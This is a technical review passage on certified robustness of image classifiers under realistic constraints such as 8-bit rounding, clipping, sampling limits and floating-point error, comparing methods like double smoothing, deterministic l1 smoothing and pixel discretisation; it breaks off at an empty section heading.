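Semantify-NN, as Li and colleagues describe it, encodes the transformation as additional neural network layers in front of the classifier. A standard verifier can then treat the transformation's parameter, such as the brightness shift, as the input of the enlarged network. The added layers can also clip a value z to the range from 0 to 1 by computing max(z, 0) − max(z − 1, 0), which takes only two ReLU units. Semantify-NN includes clipping in its brightness and contrast changes, so its certificates remain valid when an edit pushes pixels outside the range.

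DeepG, by Balunović and colleagues (2019), instead computes upper and lower limits for each pixel as linear functions of the parameter. It covers rotations with bilinear interpolation. For brightness and contrast, Li and colleagues left clipping out of their model to match DeepG and other earlier methods, which suggests that DeepG does not model clipping either.

Rounding is harder to encode exactly than clipping because it jumps from one level to the next, while the usual network units are continuous. A defender can account for it by widening the range of every pixel by half a level, or 1/510, in each direction. Either method would then give valid certificates for saved pictures. Half a level is small compared with the ranges that a rotation or brightness change produces, but bound propagation tends to widen ranges from layer to layer.

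That growth is the main weakness of these methods, and they have not scaled to networks of the size used for ImageNet. Vignetting doesn't help them the way it helps double smoothing. When Fischer and colleagues added it to DeepG, the number of CIFAR-10 pictures it certified fell from 65 to 32 out of 100.

An older method, VeriVis, avoids both interpolation and rounding errors by using nearest-neighbour interpolation, in which each new pixel copies one old pixel. The rotated picture contains only levels that were already in the file, so saving it requires no rounding. A range of angles produces only finitely many different pictures, and VeriVis can check them all. According to Fischer and colleagues, this took 714 seconds per ImageNet picture for rotations of up to 2 degrees. Checking every picture becomes infeasible with bilinear interpolation, where the pixel values vary continuously with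 the angle.

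## How much certified accuracy is lost under realistic constraints?

In experiments by Muravev and Petiushko, certified accuracy for gamma correction fell from 81 per cent in the idealised setting to between 13 and 33 per cent in the realistic one. Much of this drop probably comes from the small number of random copies in the realistic tests, which would have limited the certificates even without rounding.

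### Gamma correction in both settings

The experiments on CIFAR-10 used ResNet-20, a small network, smoothed over random gamma factors from the Rayleigh distribution. The realistic tests added double smoothing, in which the program also made 50 noisy versions of every gamma-corrected copy. An image counts towards certified accuracy only if its certificate contains the whole interval of gamma factors.

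| Data | Setting | Gamma factors | Gamma-corrected copies | Error rate α | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | idealised | 0.154–2.44 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | realistic | 0.71–1.33 | 40 | 0.001 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | realistic | 0.71–1.33 | 40 | 0.01 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | realistic | 0.86–1.15 | 20 | 0.001 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | realistic | 0.86–1.15 | 40 | 0.01 | 33% |
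| ImageNet | idealised | 0.100–2.68 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 63% |

Certified accuracy fell even though the realistic certificates had to cover much narrower intervals. Within the idealised interval, an attacker can change a mid-grey pixel from level 128 to anywhere between about 47 and 229. The two realistic intervals limit the pixel to levels 102 to 156 and 115 to 141. A certificate for the wide interval also covers the narrower ones, so the idealised accuracy for factors from 0.71 to 1.33 must be at least 81 per cent. At the same error rate, the loss is at least 68 percentage points. The only ImageNet figure is idealised and comes from a ResNet-50 network.

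The two tests on the interval from 0.71 to 1.33 differ only in the error rate, α. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 increased certified accuracy from 13 to 20 per cent, because both layers of smoothing abstained less often, but it weakened the guarantee. The two tests on the narrower interval differ in both the error rate and the number of copies, so they don't show how much each contributed to the rise from 18 to 33 per cent.

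Muravev and Petiushko give two reasons for the overall drop. Double smoothing required too much computation to run with 1,000 gamma-corrected copies, and the base classifier had to tolerate Gaussian noise. They did not measure the two effects separately, but their formulas can be used to estimate how much the number of copies matters.

### The number of votes

The following calculations are not in the paper. If all n copies vote for the same class, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that class's share is α^(1/n). For 40 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.841. Double smoothing then subtracts ρ, the allowance for unreliable votes, which is 0.111 here. This leaves 0.730, which certifies factors from 0.67 to 1.38. This is the widest range any picture could have received, however robust the classifier was.

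For 20 copies, the bound is 0.708 before the deduction and 0.597 after it, which gives an interval from 0.863 to 1.145. The table's interval is slightly wider, from 0.86 to 1.15, and the formulas as written would not certify any picture for it. The reported 18 per cent presumably depends on rounding or on a detail of the calculation that the paper does not describe. In either case, all 20 votes had to agree for a picture to be certified.

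The next table gives the number of votes a picture needs for each realistic certificate, with and without the deduction, assuming the runner-up class could hold all the remaining votes.

| Gamma factors | α | Votes cast | Needed without ρ | Needed with ρ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71–1.33 | 0.001 | 40 | 37 | 40 | 13% |
| 0.71–1.33 | 0.01 | 40 | 36 | 39 | 20% |
| 0.86–1.15 | 0.001 | 20 | 19 | 20, barely | 18% |
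| 0.86–1.15 | 0.01 | 40 | 32 | 36 | 33% |

Suppose 97 per cent of a picture's gamma-corrected copies would produce a vote for the right class. With 40 random copies, the program can certify the picture for factors from 0.71 to 1.33 only if all 40 votes are right. The chance of that is about 30 per cent, so certification would usually fail. With 1,000 copies, about 86 per cent of the votes would be enough for the same range, so the picture would almost certainly be certified. About 76 per cent would be enough for factors from 0.86 to 1.15.

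The idealised results also depend on the number of copies. With 40 copies and no rounding, the widest possible certificate runs from 0.50 to 1.63, so certified accuracy for factors from 0.154 to 2.44 would be zero instead of 81 per cent. The wider interval corresponds to 995 votes out of 1,000. The ImageNet interval, from 0.100 to 2.68, is the widest that 1,000 votes can certify, so 63 per cent of the ImageNet pictures must have received the right label on every copy.

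The inner layer of smoothing has the same difficulty. To certify a radius of E, the bound on the conversion error, 48 or 49 of the 50 noisy versions must agree at α = 0.001, and 46 or 47 at α = 0.01. With 1,000 noisy versions at α = 0.001, the required share would drop to about 81 or 85 per cent.

### The deduction and the Gaussian noise

More copies would not remove the whole loss. Since ρ is 0.111, the adjusted share of the top class cannot exceed 0.889 even if infinitely many copies all agree. The certificate can then cover factors from 0.41 to 1.78 at most, so it cannot match the interval from the idealised CIFAR-10 test.

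Tolerating the noise also lowers accuracy. Muravev and Petiushko found that σ = 0.25 gave the best results for their networks. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments with the same noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 77 per cent on clean pictures and 61 per cent at a certified radius of 0.25. The bounds on the conversion error for gamma correction, 0.18 and 0.22, lie between radii of 0 and 0.25. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and a gamma-corrected picture may be harder to classify than an ordinary one. It suggests that noise alone would lower certified accuracy by perhaps 5 to 20 points, far less than the observed drop.

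Rounding still causes part of the loss, because it is the reason for the inner layer and the deduction. But the fall from 81 to 13 per cent also includes the loss from using a small sample, so it cannot be used to estimate the loss from 8-bit storage alone.

A fairly simple experiment would separate the effect of the number of copies from the effect of 8-bit storage. It would certify the same pictures for the same interval with 40 and with 1,000 gamma-corrected copies, each with and without 8-bit rounding. The noise-trained base classifier and the inner layer would stay in place throughout, with E set to zero when there is no rounding. Repeating the test at 10 and 12 bits would show how quickly the effect of rounding disappears.

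With 1,000 gamma-corrected copies of a picture and 50 noisy versions of each copy, the network runs 50,000 times per picture, half as often as in Cohen and colleagues' standard procedure.

A drop in certified accuracy also does not mean that the classifier has become correspondingly easier to fool. In the idealised setting, Muravev and Petiushko tested actual robustness by moving the gamma factor away from 1 in small steps until the label was wrong. The smoothed classifier did about as well as an unsmoothed network trained on gamma-corrected pictures. They conclude that smoothing adds a guarantee without changing the network's robustness much. A certificate for a saved picture may therefore fail only because there were too few votes to complete the proof.

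### Volume changes at 16 bits

Fischer and colleagues tested double smoothing on one-second recordings of spoken commands, stored in 16 bits, which gives some idea of how the method performs when rounding errors are small. To certify the classifier against volume changes, they estimated E at 0.005 and used 150 random volume changes with 400 noisy versions of each.

The base classifier labelled 93 of 100 recordings correctly. Double smoothing certified 92 of them for changes of up to 1 decibel, 89 for up to 2 and 83 for up to 3. A change of 3 decibels multiplies the signal by about 1.41. The paper also reports 69 certified recordings at 4 decibels, but its estimate of E covers only changes of up to 3 decibels.

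The loss at small volume changes is therefore a single recording. This is consistent with the view that double smoothing itself reduces certified accuracy only slightly when the conversion error is tiny and there are enough copies, although sound and images differ too much to compare directly. The certificates also have a large gap, because the bound E held for only about three-quarters of recordings.

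### Rotation

The rotation results from Fischer and colleagues apply to the realistic setting because their estimates of E account for both interpolation and 8-bit rounding. The table shows certified accuracy for three ways of bounding the error. "Covered" is the share of images for which the bound E holds. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet sorted into ten classes instead of a thousand.

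| Bound on the error | Data | Rotation up to | Rotated copies | Covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One E for the dataset | MNIST | 30° | 200 | 99% | 85% |
| One E for the dataset | CIFAR-10 | 30° | 50 | 99% | 19% |
| One E for the dataset | CIFAR-10 | 30° | 200 | 99% | 25% |
| One E for the dataset | Restricted ImageNet | 30°, random | 50 | 97% | 61% |
| One E for the dataset | Restricted ImageNet | 30°, random | 50 | 99% | 50% |
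| One E for the dataset | ImageNet | 30°, random | 50 | 75% | 12% |
| One E for the dataset | ImageNet | 30°, random | 50 | 97% | 9% |
| One E for the dataset | ImageNet | 30°, random | 50 | 99% | 6% |
| Separate E for each test picture | MNIST | 30° | 200 | – | 90% |
| Separate E for each test picture | CIFAR-10 | 30° | 50 | – | 22% |
| Separate E for each test picture | ImageNet | 30°, random | 200 | – | 16% |
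| Bound over all possible originals | MNIST | 10° | 200 | – | 81% |

The paper's main result is the 50 per cent for Restricted ImageNet. Like all the rows marked "random", it formally holds only against an attacker who picks angles at random.

The certified accuracies need to be read together with the share of pictures the bound covers. On ImageNet, the smallest E gives the highest certified accuracy, 12 per cent, but the bound may fail for 25 per cent of pictures, which could include every picture that received a certificate. With the middle value of E, the bound fails for at most 3 per cent, so at least 6 per cent of pictures have valid certificates. With the largest E, at least 5 per cent do.

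Certified accuracy also depends on the number of copies. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 200 rotated copies raised certified accuracy at 30 degrees from 19 to 25 per cent, with the same network and E. At 0 degrees it rose only from 31 to 32 per cent. Under the smoothing formula, certifying 30 degrees takes 49 of 50 votes (98 per cent), but only about 182 of 200 (91 per cent). If all the copies agree, the largest angle that can be certified is about 37 degrees with 50 copies and about 57 with 200. The median certified radius on MNIST was 57.22 degrees, exactly the limit for 200 copies.

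A result missing from the table allows a similar comparison for ImageNet with a separate E for each picture. Certified accuracy was 11 per cent with 50 copies and 16 per cent with 200. But the two tests also used different amounts of Gaussian noise, which may explain some of the difference.

Most of the loss occurs before the certificate has to cover any rotation. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 91 per cent accuracy on unrotated pictures, while the network trained to handle noise and rotations reached 56 per cent. Double smoothing with 200 copies lowered this to 32 per cent at 0 degrees, and extending the certificate to 30 degrees lowered it to 25 per cent. Although the ordinary network had a different architecture, requiring a noise-tolerant classifier clearly reduced accuracy far more than extending the range of angles did. On MNIST, where classification is easy even with noise, the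 corresponding figures were 99, 98, 89 and 85 per cent.

Fischer and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing ImageNet with its restricted version. The images are the same size and the program used the same values of E, but the base classifier was 78 per cent accurate with ten classes and only 38 per cent with a thousand. The researchers expect progress on additive certificates to improve their method directly, and the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 has risen from Cohen and colleagues' 49 per cent to 74. The rotation results from 2020 therefore probably understate what double smoothing could achieve now, though a large denoiser would have to process every noisy version of every rotated copy.

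Guarantees for a received picture were feasible only on MNIST. Besides the 81 per cent in the table, Fischer and colleagues tested the dataset-wide E on 100 digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30 degrees. For 91 of them, the program proved that the label matched the original's, and the label was correct. Translations were harder to certify. The program certified 59 per cent of digits for shifts of up to one pixel when it had to allow for every possible original, and 82 per cent for shifts of up to two pixels when it used a separate E for each known original.

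### Certificates based on sample angles

The table gives Li and colleagues' certified accuracies for several kinds of image edit, measured on 500 test images per dataset. They certify rotations at sample angles.

| Edit | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 87.0% | 70.0% | clipping |
| Brightness and contrast, each ±40% | 82.4% | 61.4% | clipping and rounding |
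| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 16 (CIFAR-10) or 36 (ImageNet) | 63.6% | 51.6% | rounding |
| Translation, up to 20 (CIFAR-10) or 100 pixels (ImageNet) | 80.8% | 50.0% | loss of pixels at the edge |
| Rotation, ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% | rounding of the saved picture |
| Scaling, ±30% | 58.8% | 26.4% | rounding of the saved picture |

The paper has only idealised results for brightness, contrast and blur, so the certified accuracy lost to rounding and clipping is unknown for these edits. The loss could be large for brightness, where clipping errors are too big for double smoothing to handle.

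Some results for rotation help estimate how much certified accuracy is lost to rounding. Li and colleagues combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with brightness changes of up to 20 per cent, and certified 61.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures. When they also allowed an arbitrary extra perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.05, the figure fell to 55.2 per cent. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and brightness changes of up to 10 per cent, the extra perturbation lowered it from 70.2 to 64.2 per cent. The worst-case error from saving a CIFAR-10 picture in 8 bits is 0.109, about twice this extra perturbation, so fully allowing for rounding would probably lower certified accuracy by more than six percentage points.

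On ImageNet, the same extra perturbation reduced certified accuracy only from 26.8 to 26.6 per cent. This is weak evidence about the effect of rounding, because the worst-case rounding error for an ImageNet image is 0.76, about 15 times the size of that perturbation.

### Why the rotation results cannot be ranked

For rotations of up to 30 degrees, Fischer and colleagues report 50 per cent certified accuracy and Li and colleagues report 30.4 per cent. These results aren't directly comparable, because the first is for ten classes and the second is for a thousand, which is a much harder task. On full ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues' method reached at most 16 per cent.

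Even the 16 and 30.4 per cent figures are not directly comparable. The 30.4 per cent figure holds for every angle in the range, including angles chosen by an attacker who knows the classifier, while the 16 per cent figure formally covers only random angles. However, only the 16 per cent figure allows for 8-bit rounding. The two teams also trained their networks differently, and Li's team started some of its ImageNet networks from models that already had strong additive certificates. Li and colleagues accepted an error rate of 0.1 per cent per certificate, compared with the other team's 1 per cent.

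Li and colleagues list the two methods side by side and note that the 16 per cent is for random attacks. On CIFAR-10, where both methods cover all angles, sampling the angles certified 63.6 per cent of pictures for rotations of 30 degrees, while double smoothing certified 22 per cent. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, so sampling the angles is probably the better method for rotations of a known original.

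DeepG, which uses bound propagation, comes close to the sampling method for small rotations of CIFAR-10 images. In the same comparison, DeepG certified 62.5 per cent for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and the sampling method certified 70.6 per cent. At 30 degrees, DeepG certified only 10.6 per cent.

A high rank would in any case be weak evidence of resistance to real attacks. When Li and colleagues attacked their smoothed ImageNet classifier with rotations, it remained correct on 37.8 per cent of pictures. An undefended network remained correct on 37.0 per cent under their adaptive attacks, which adjust to the classifier, and on 40.0 per cent under random ones. On ImageNet, the defence therefore gives no clear gain in measured robustness, although it provides a proof for 30.4 per cent of pictures. On CIFAR-10, it provides both proofs and a measured gain. Under adaptive attacks of up to 30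 degrees, the defended classifier was correct on 69.4 per cent of pictures, compared with 21.4 per cent for the undefended network.

### A scaling error too large to absorb

When Muravev and Petiushko shrank images and then enlarged them to their original size, the interpolation error was too large for double smoothing.

If a CIFAR-10 image has a faint pattern of columns alternating between levels 120 and 136, halving its width by averaging neighbouring columns makes every pixel 128, and enlarging it again cannot restore the pattern. Each colour value is then off by 8 levels, an ℓ2 error of 1.74. This is about ten times the bound of 0.18 for gamma correction, and well beyond what Gaussian smoothing with σ = 0.25 can certify.

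Some of the preprocessing that made rotation manageable also applies to this edit, but it did not solve the problem. Muravev and Petiushko report no certified accuracy.

Li and colleagues' results, 58.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 26.4 per cent on ImageNet, are for a different kind of scaling, in which a shrunken image stays small and is surrounded by black pixels. Muravev and Petiushko acknowledge that the same sampling approach could handle their version. They had hoped instead to draw random scale factors from a distribution that favours shrinking, because shrinking does more damage than enlarging. The sampling approach draws no random scale factors, so it cannot use this asymmetry.

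## Can a certificate prove more by using the pixel grid and the pixel bounds?

Proofs for real-valued vectors also have to rule out harmful perturbations that no image file can store. A defender who uses the pixel grid and the pixel bounds can ignore these. For ℓ1 perturbations, this lets the defender count a smoothed classifier's votes exactly instead of estimating them from random noisy copies of the image.

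### Thresholds in place of added noise

Smoothing against ℓ1 perturbations usually adds uniform noise, an independent random number between −λ and λ for each colour value. Lee and colleagues proved in 2019 how much an attack can change the vote under this noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used it to set the record for ℓ1 certificates, but the method still needs 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

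*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) replaces the added noise with random thresholds. For λ of at least ½, the method processes each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, as follows.

1. Draw a threshold s between 0 and 2λ, with every position equally likely.
2. If s is below 1, it splits the range into two parts. Replace the colour value by the midpoint of the part that contains it.
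3. If s is 1 or more, replace the colour value by ½, which carries no information about the original.

A value of 0.3 becomes 0.25 if the threshold is 0.5, and 0.6 if the threshold is 0.2. An attack that raises the value to 0.4 affects the noisy copy only if the threshold falls between 0.3 and 0.4, which has a probability of 0.1/(2λ). The chance that the copy changes at all is at most the sum of these probabilities over the whole image, which is ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), where ‖δ‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation. Lee and colleagues' theorem gives the same bound for uniform noise.

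The sum is a valid upper limit even if the thresholds of different pixels depend on one another. In an 8-bit image, the thresholds only need to lie halfway between neighbouring levels, which leaves 2λ · 255 positions for each value. Independent thresholds would give (2λ · 255)^d combinations for d colour values, far too many to classify. Levine and Feizi instead draw a single number for the whole image and add a fixed offset to get the threshold for each colour value, starting again from 0 when the sum passes 2λ. This leaves only 2λ · 255 possible copies, and the program classifies them all. With the strongest noise they tested, λ is about 6.06 and there are 3,091 copies.

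The proof is a counting argument. Raising a value from level 100 to 103 passes the thresholds at 100.5, 101.5 and 102.5, and each threshold occurs in exactly one copy. An attacker who changes the image by k levels in total can therefore alter at most k votes. Each altered vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two, so the label cannot change while k is less than half the lead. If the winner has 2,600 of the 3,091 votes and the runner-up has 398, the lead is 2,202. The certificate then covers every change of up to 1,100 levels in total, an ℓ1 radius of about 4.3.

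The offsets are there to keep the copies recognisable. If all colour values shared one threshold, about 92 per cent of the copies at this noise level would be uniformly grey. With different offsets, every copy of a CIFAR-10 picture keeps some information about roughly 250 of its 3,072 values.

The same shortcut does not work with added noise. Levine and Feizi give a two-pixel counterexample in which the program adds the same random number to both pixels. The base classifier checks whether the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The shared noise cancels out, so the answer is always yes for the picture (0.8, 0.2) and always no for (0.6, 0.4). The two pictures are 0.4 apart in the ℓ1 norm. With λ = ½, the theorem for independent noise would limit the change in vote share to 0.4, but here the share moves from 1 to 0.

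Unlike most certificates, this one is stronger for digital images than for real-valued ones. An attacker who can use real numbers can move a stored value from level 100 to 100.51, which crosses a threshold with a change about half the size of a full level. The certified radius against such an attacker would be only half as large.

### Certified accuracy for ℓ1 perturbations

The table compares the two kinds of noise on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using the best noise level and training method for each radius. The second column converts the radius into a total number of levels.

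| ℓ1 radius | Total change in levels | Uniform noise | Deterministic thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 127 | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 255 | 60.4% | 63.1% |
| 2.0 | 510 | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| 3.0 | 765 | 38.6% | 42.7% |
| 4.0 | 1,020 | 27.1% | 36.5% |

Part of the gain comes from counting votes exactly. An exact count needs no safety margin for sampling error. It also includes the runner-up's votes, so a picture can receive a certificate even if the winning class has less than half the votes. To isolate this effect, Levine and Feizi also tested independent random thresholds. At medium noise levels these did about as well as uniform noise, so the improvement there comes mainly from exact counting.

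At high noise levels, most of the improvement comes from the way the thresholds represent missing information. With uniform noise and λ = 1.5, any noisy value between −0.5 and 1.5 could have come from any original value, so the network has to learn to ignore that whole range. With thresholds, it has to ignore only the value ½.

The deterministic method has no failure probability, and it is also faster. At the strongest noise, it took 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise on the same graphics card. The fixed offsets come from a random number generator, but using two other sets of offsets changed the best certified accuracies by at most 0.65 percentage points.

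*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 84.3 per cent for an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1 per cent for a radius of 3.0. Its method propagates the noise through a linear approximation of the network and replaces the vote with a fitted probability distribution. The paper calls the result statistically sound, but a linear approximation can be wrong away from the point where it was made. Unless a proof bounds that error, the radius is an estimate, and these figures should not be ranked against the exact counts in the table.

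### Noise for images with few levels

Noise can be discrete, moving values only between permitted levels. The benefit is easiest to see in black-and-white images, where the simplest discrete noise flips each pixel with a fixed probability, here 0.2.

Suppose an attacker flips one pixel. The noisy copies show that pixel's original colour with probability 0.8 before the attack and 0.2 after it. If the top class starts with a vote share of 0.9, the worst possible base classifier concentrates those votes on the copies that the attack makes rarer. It gives the top class all the copies with the original colour, a share of 0.8, and half of the others, a share of 0.1. After the attack, these shares become 0.2 and 0.4, for a total of 0.6. The top class still has a majority, so the certificate covers any single flipped pixel.

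Gaussian smoothing can produce exactly the same votes, because Gaussian noise with σ = 0.594, followed by rounding to black or white, also flips each pixel with probability 0.2. For a vote share of 0.9, the Gaussian theorem gives a radius of 0.76. Flipping one pixel is a change of size 1, so the theorem does not certify the prediction against even one flipped pixel. The next table gives the vote share that each proof needs.

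| Pixels flipped | Gaussian theorem | Proof for discrete noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 96.9% |

The classifier and the votes are identical. The second proof does better because it only has to exclude attacks that produce a black-and-white image.

With 256 levels, similar noise can replace a value with any other level. The certificate then covers attacks that change a limited number of values by any amount. Levine and Feizi credit Lee and colleagues with a smoothing certificate for this threat model, called ℓ0. Using stored levels also helps with errors in the computer's arithmetic. Voráček and Hein obtain certificates for quantised input that remain sound despite these errors, at essentially the usual speed.

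### What the pixel bounds add

An attacker's image must also stay within the pixel range, since a program can easily detect one that does not. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, point out that earlier smoothing certificates did not use this constraint. They derive new formulas that considerably enlarge ℓ1 certificates without changing the classifier or the noise.

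The geometry of uniform noise shows why the bounds can help. The noisy copies of an image fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, and an attack shifts this cube. Votes can change only in the part of the shifted cube that doesn't overlap the original cube. The overlapping share is the product of 1 − |δᵢ|/(2λ) over all colour values, where δᵢ is the change to the i-th value.

For a fixed ℓ1 norm, the overlap is smallest when the attacker puts the whole change into one value. With a norm of 4 and λ = 4, the overlap would then be one half, and only a unanimous vote could be certified. But no colour value can change by more than 1, so the attacker has to spread the change over at least four values. The overlap is then at least (7/8)⁴, or 0.586, and a vote share of 91.4 per cent is enough. For the same norm with λ = 6.06, this limit lowers the required share from 83 to 79 per cent.

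This argument does not apply to the deterministic thresholds. One number sets all of them, so changes to different pixels can affect different copies, and the altered votes may add up.

For ℓ2 perturbations, no proof that uses only the vote shares at one image can certify a larger radius than the usual one. In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022) use transitivity to see whether additional information can increase the radius. If two images have the same label, every point in the certified ball around one also has that label, even if it lies outside the ball around the other.

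Without the pixel bounds, a second ball around a neighbouring image x′ cannot enlarge the certified radius at x. In Gaussian smoothing, the radius R′ at x′ exceeds the radius at x by at most d, the distance between the two images, so the largest ball around x that fits inside the second ball is no larger than the first. The pixel bounds can change this. Suppose x′ is a copy of x with some black pixels made slightly brighter. No valid attack can make a black pixel darker, so the second ball does not need to cover images in which those pixels are darker than in x. Every valid image within √(R′² − d²) of x therefore lies in the second ball.

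For example, suppose the radius at x is 0.30, the distance from x to x′ is 0.20 and the radius at x′ is 0.45. The ball around x′ then covers every valid image within 0.40 of x, whereas without the pixel bounds it would guarantee only 0.25. The radius at x increases only if the radius at x′ is above 0.36, and the program has to find and certify such a neighbour. Slightly brighter shadows may not make a photograph much easier to classify, so the gain in this example may not be typical.

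### Coarser pixels

A defender can also impose a much coarser grid than the file format. Pixel discretisation replaces every pixel with the nearest colour from a short list, called a codebook, before classification. This removes a perturbation completely if no pixel moves far enough to get a different codebook colour.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, use this to build a certificate. For each pixel, they list the codebook colours it could receive after a perturbation of ℓ∞ norm at most ε. They then classify every combination of these colours. If every combination gets the right label, no perturbation within that bound can change the label.

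On MNIST, a codebook with one colour near black and one near white is enough for high accuracy. Only pixels within ε of the midpoint between the two colours can switch from one to the other, and most digits have few of these pixels. A digit with 20 of them has about a million combinations, few enough to check. Chen and colleagues gave up on a digit when the number of combinations exceeded a limit of between 2²⁵ and 2³⁰.

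| ε | In levels | Certified | Too many combinations | Wrong label found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 97.43% | 0.43% | 2.14% |
| 0.10 | 26 | 96.43% | 1.30% | 2.27% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 69.01% | 29.18% | 1.81% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 24.96% | 74.38% | 0.66% |
| 0.30 | 77 | 4.31% | 95.67% | 0.02% |

At ε = 0.1, the best earlier certified accuracy was 94.18 per cent, from a much more complicated method. At ε = 0.3, the certificate is almost useless because of computational limits, so it tells us little about the classifier. With a network trained on adversarial examples, the same defence kept about 97 per cent accuracy under a strong attack of that size. The true robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 is therefore between 4 and 97 per cent.

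Natural photographs lack the gap between dark and light that makes MNIST easy. A codebook with few, widely separated colours loses details that the classifier needs, but adding more colours puts them so close together that a small perturbation moves pixels from one to another. Chen and colleagues measured this by counting the discretised pictures that an attacker could produce. In the median MNIST digit, about 47 of the 784 pixels could switch colour. For the median CIFAR-10 picture and a codebook of 300 colours, the attacker could produce about 300²⁷⁶ pictures, too many for any program to check.

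Attacks confirmed that the 300-colour codebook itself gave little protection, so the problem was not just the proof. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and perturbations of up to 2 levels, the codebook raised accuracy under attack only from 4.2 to 7.6 per cent. For a network trained on adversarial examples and perturbations of up to 8 levels, accuracy rose from 45.5 to 46.9 per cent. With two colours and retraining, the ordinary network reached 46.7 per cent under attack, but its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 95 to 68.5 per cent.

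### A codebook for each picture

Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020), in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, reply that a single picture may have well-separated colours even if the dataset as a whole does not. For example, a stop sign is mostly red and white. They therefore compute a new codebook for each picture.

They prove an advantage for an artificial version of MNIST, in which each digit has exactly two grey levels at least w apart. The program finds the darkest and lightest pixels and splits the pixels into two groups at the midpoint between those values. This recovers the original groups after any perturbation of less than w/4 per pixel. Suppose the levels are 100 and 140 and the attacker may move each pixel by up to 9. The dark pixels then stay at or below 109, the light ones at or above 131, and the midpoint lies between 111 and 129. The program can recolour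 the groups as black and white, so accuracy under attack equals accuracy on clean black-and-white digits. With any fixed codebook, some of these digits have a level so close to a boundary between codebook colours that changing pixels by one grey level can split a group.

Photographs have more than two colours, and for real datasets Feng and colleagues report measurements, not proofs. Their full method blurs the picture before choosing the codebook, because the attacker also influences which colours the program chooses. The blur is stronger away from edges. Against attacks that took the defence into account, the method raised accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations from 20.15 to 38.46 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 12.09 to 52.44 per cent on RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs. Under ℓ∞ perturbations, accuracy on RESISC45 rose from 43.89 to 53.33 per cent. These results weaken the conclusion that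 discretisation works only on the simplest datasets, but a stronger attack could still lower the accuracies.

### Dithering

*Dithering Defense* tests Floyd–Steinberg dithering, a different way to coarsen pixels, on current large vision models. The method goes through the picture row by row, rounds each value to one of K levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbours it has not yet reached. A blur then smooths out the resulting dots.

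The table shows classification accuracy for DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, on the PASCAL VOC photographs. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 3 levels. In the last column, the attacker knew about the dithering and rounded pixels during the search.

| Defence | Clean pictures | Strongest standard attack | Attacker who knows of the dithering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.39% | – |
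| Plain rounding, K = 3 | 85.85% | 65.66% | – |
| Dithering, K = 3 | 91.74% | 75.23% | 69.33% |
| Blur only | 90.83% | 69.72% | 67.37% |
| Dithering, K = 3, and blur | 90.83% | 79.55% | 77.33% |

Dithering clearly works better than plain rounding at the same number of levels. But the blur alone provides most of the protection, and dithering adds about ten percentage points.

All of this evidence is empirical. The informed attack, as described, imitates the rounding but not the blur, although an attacker could easily include both. It also had trouble finding perturbations when it rounded the picture at every step, and even the undefended network kept 91.61 per cent accuracy. The 77 per cent figure may therefore be too high.

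A certificate like the one for MNIST would be hard to obtain with dithering, which passes errors from pixel to pixel. Changing one value can alter the rounding of many later ones, so the program can't list the possible results separately for each pixel. Randomised smoothing could certify the whole pipeline, as it does with a denoiser, but the network would also have to recognise pictures with noise added before the dithering.

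## Does the computer's own rounding invalidate certificates?

The proofs ignore the rounding that happens when an image is saved in 8 bits. They also ignore the rounding a computer applies to the result of almost every calculation, both in the network and in the program that computes the certificate. These errors are usually below a millionth of the value, but they can make a certificate false. Researchers have shown this most clearly with classifiers they built for the purpose. In tests so far, certificates for ordinary networks have failed only by tiny margins.

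### Floating-point numbers

Computers normally store a real number in floating-point form, as a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The numbers it can store are therefore unevenly spaced, about 0.00000006 apart just below 1 and 1/16 apart just below a million. To add two numbers, the computer aligns their exponents and rounds the sum to the nearest number it can store. This rounding can lose small amounts. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction is done first.

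Rounding also makes some sums impossible. Voráček and Hein illustrate this with a toy 8-bit format, whose numbers are 0.25 apart between 4 and 8 and 0.125 apart between 2 and 4. Adding −4.5 to 6.5 gives 2, and adding −4.25, the next number in the format, gives 2.25. The format can store 2.125, but no number added to 6.5 produces it, so if a pixel plus noise equals 2.125, the pixel cannot have been 6.5.

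### A false certificate for one pixel

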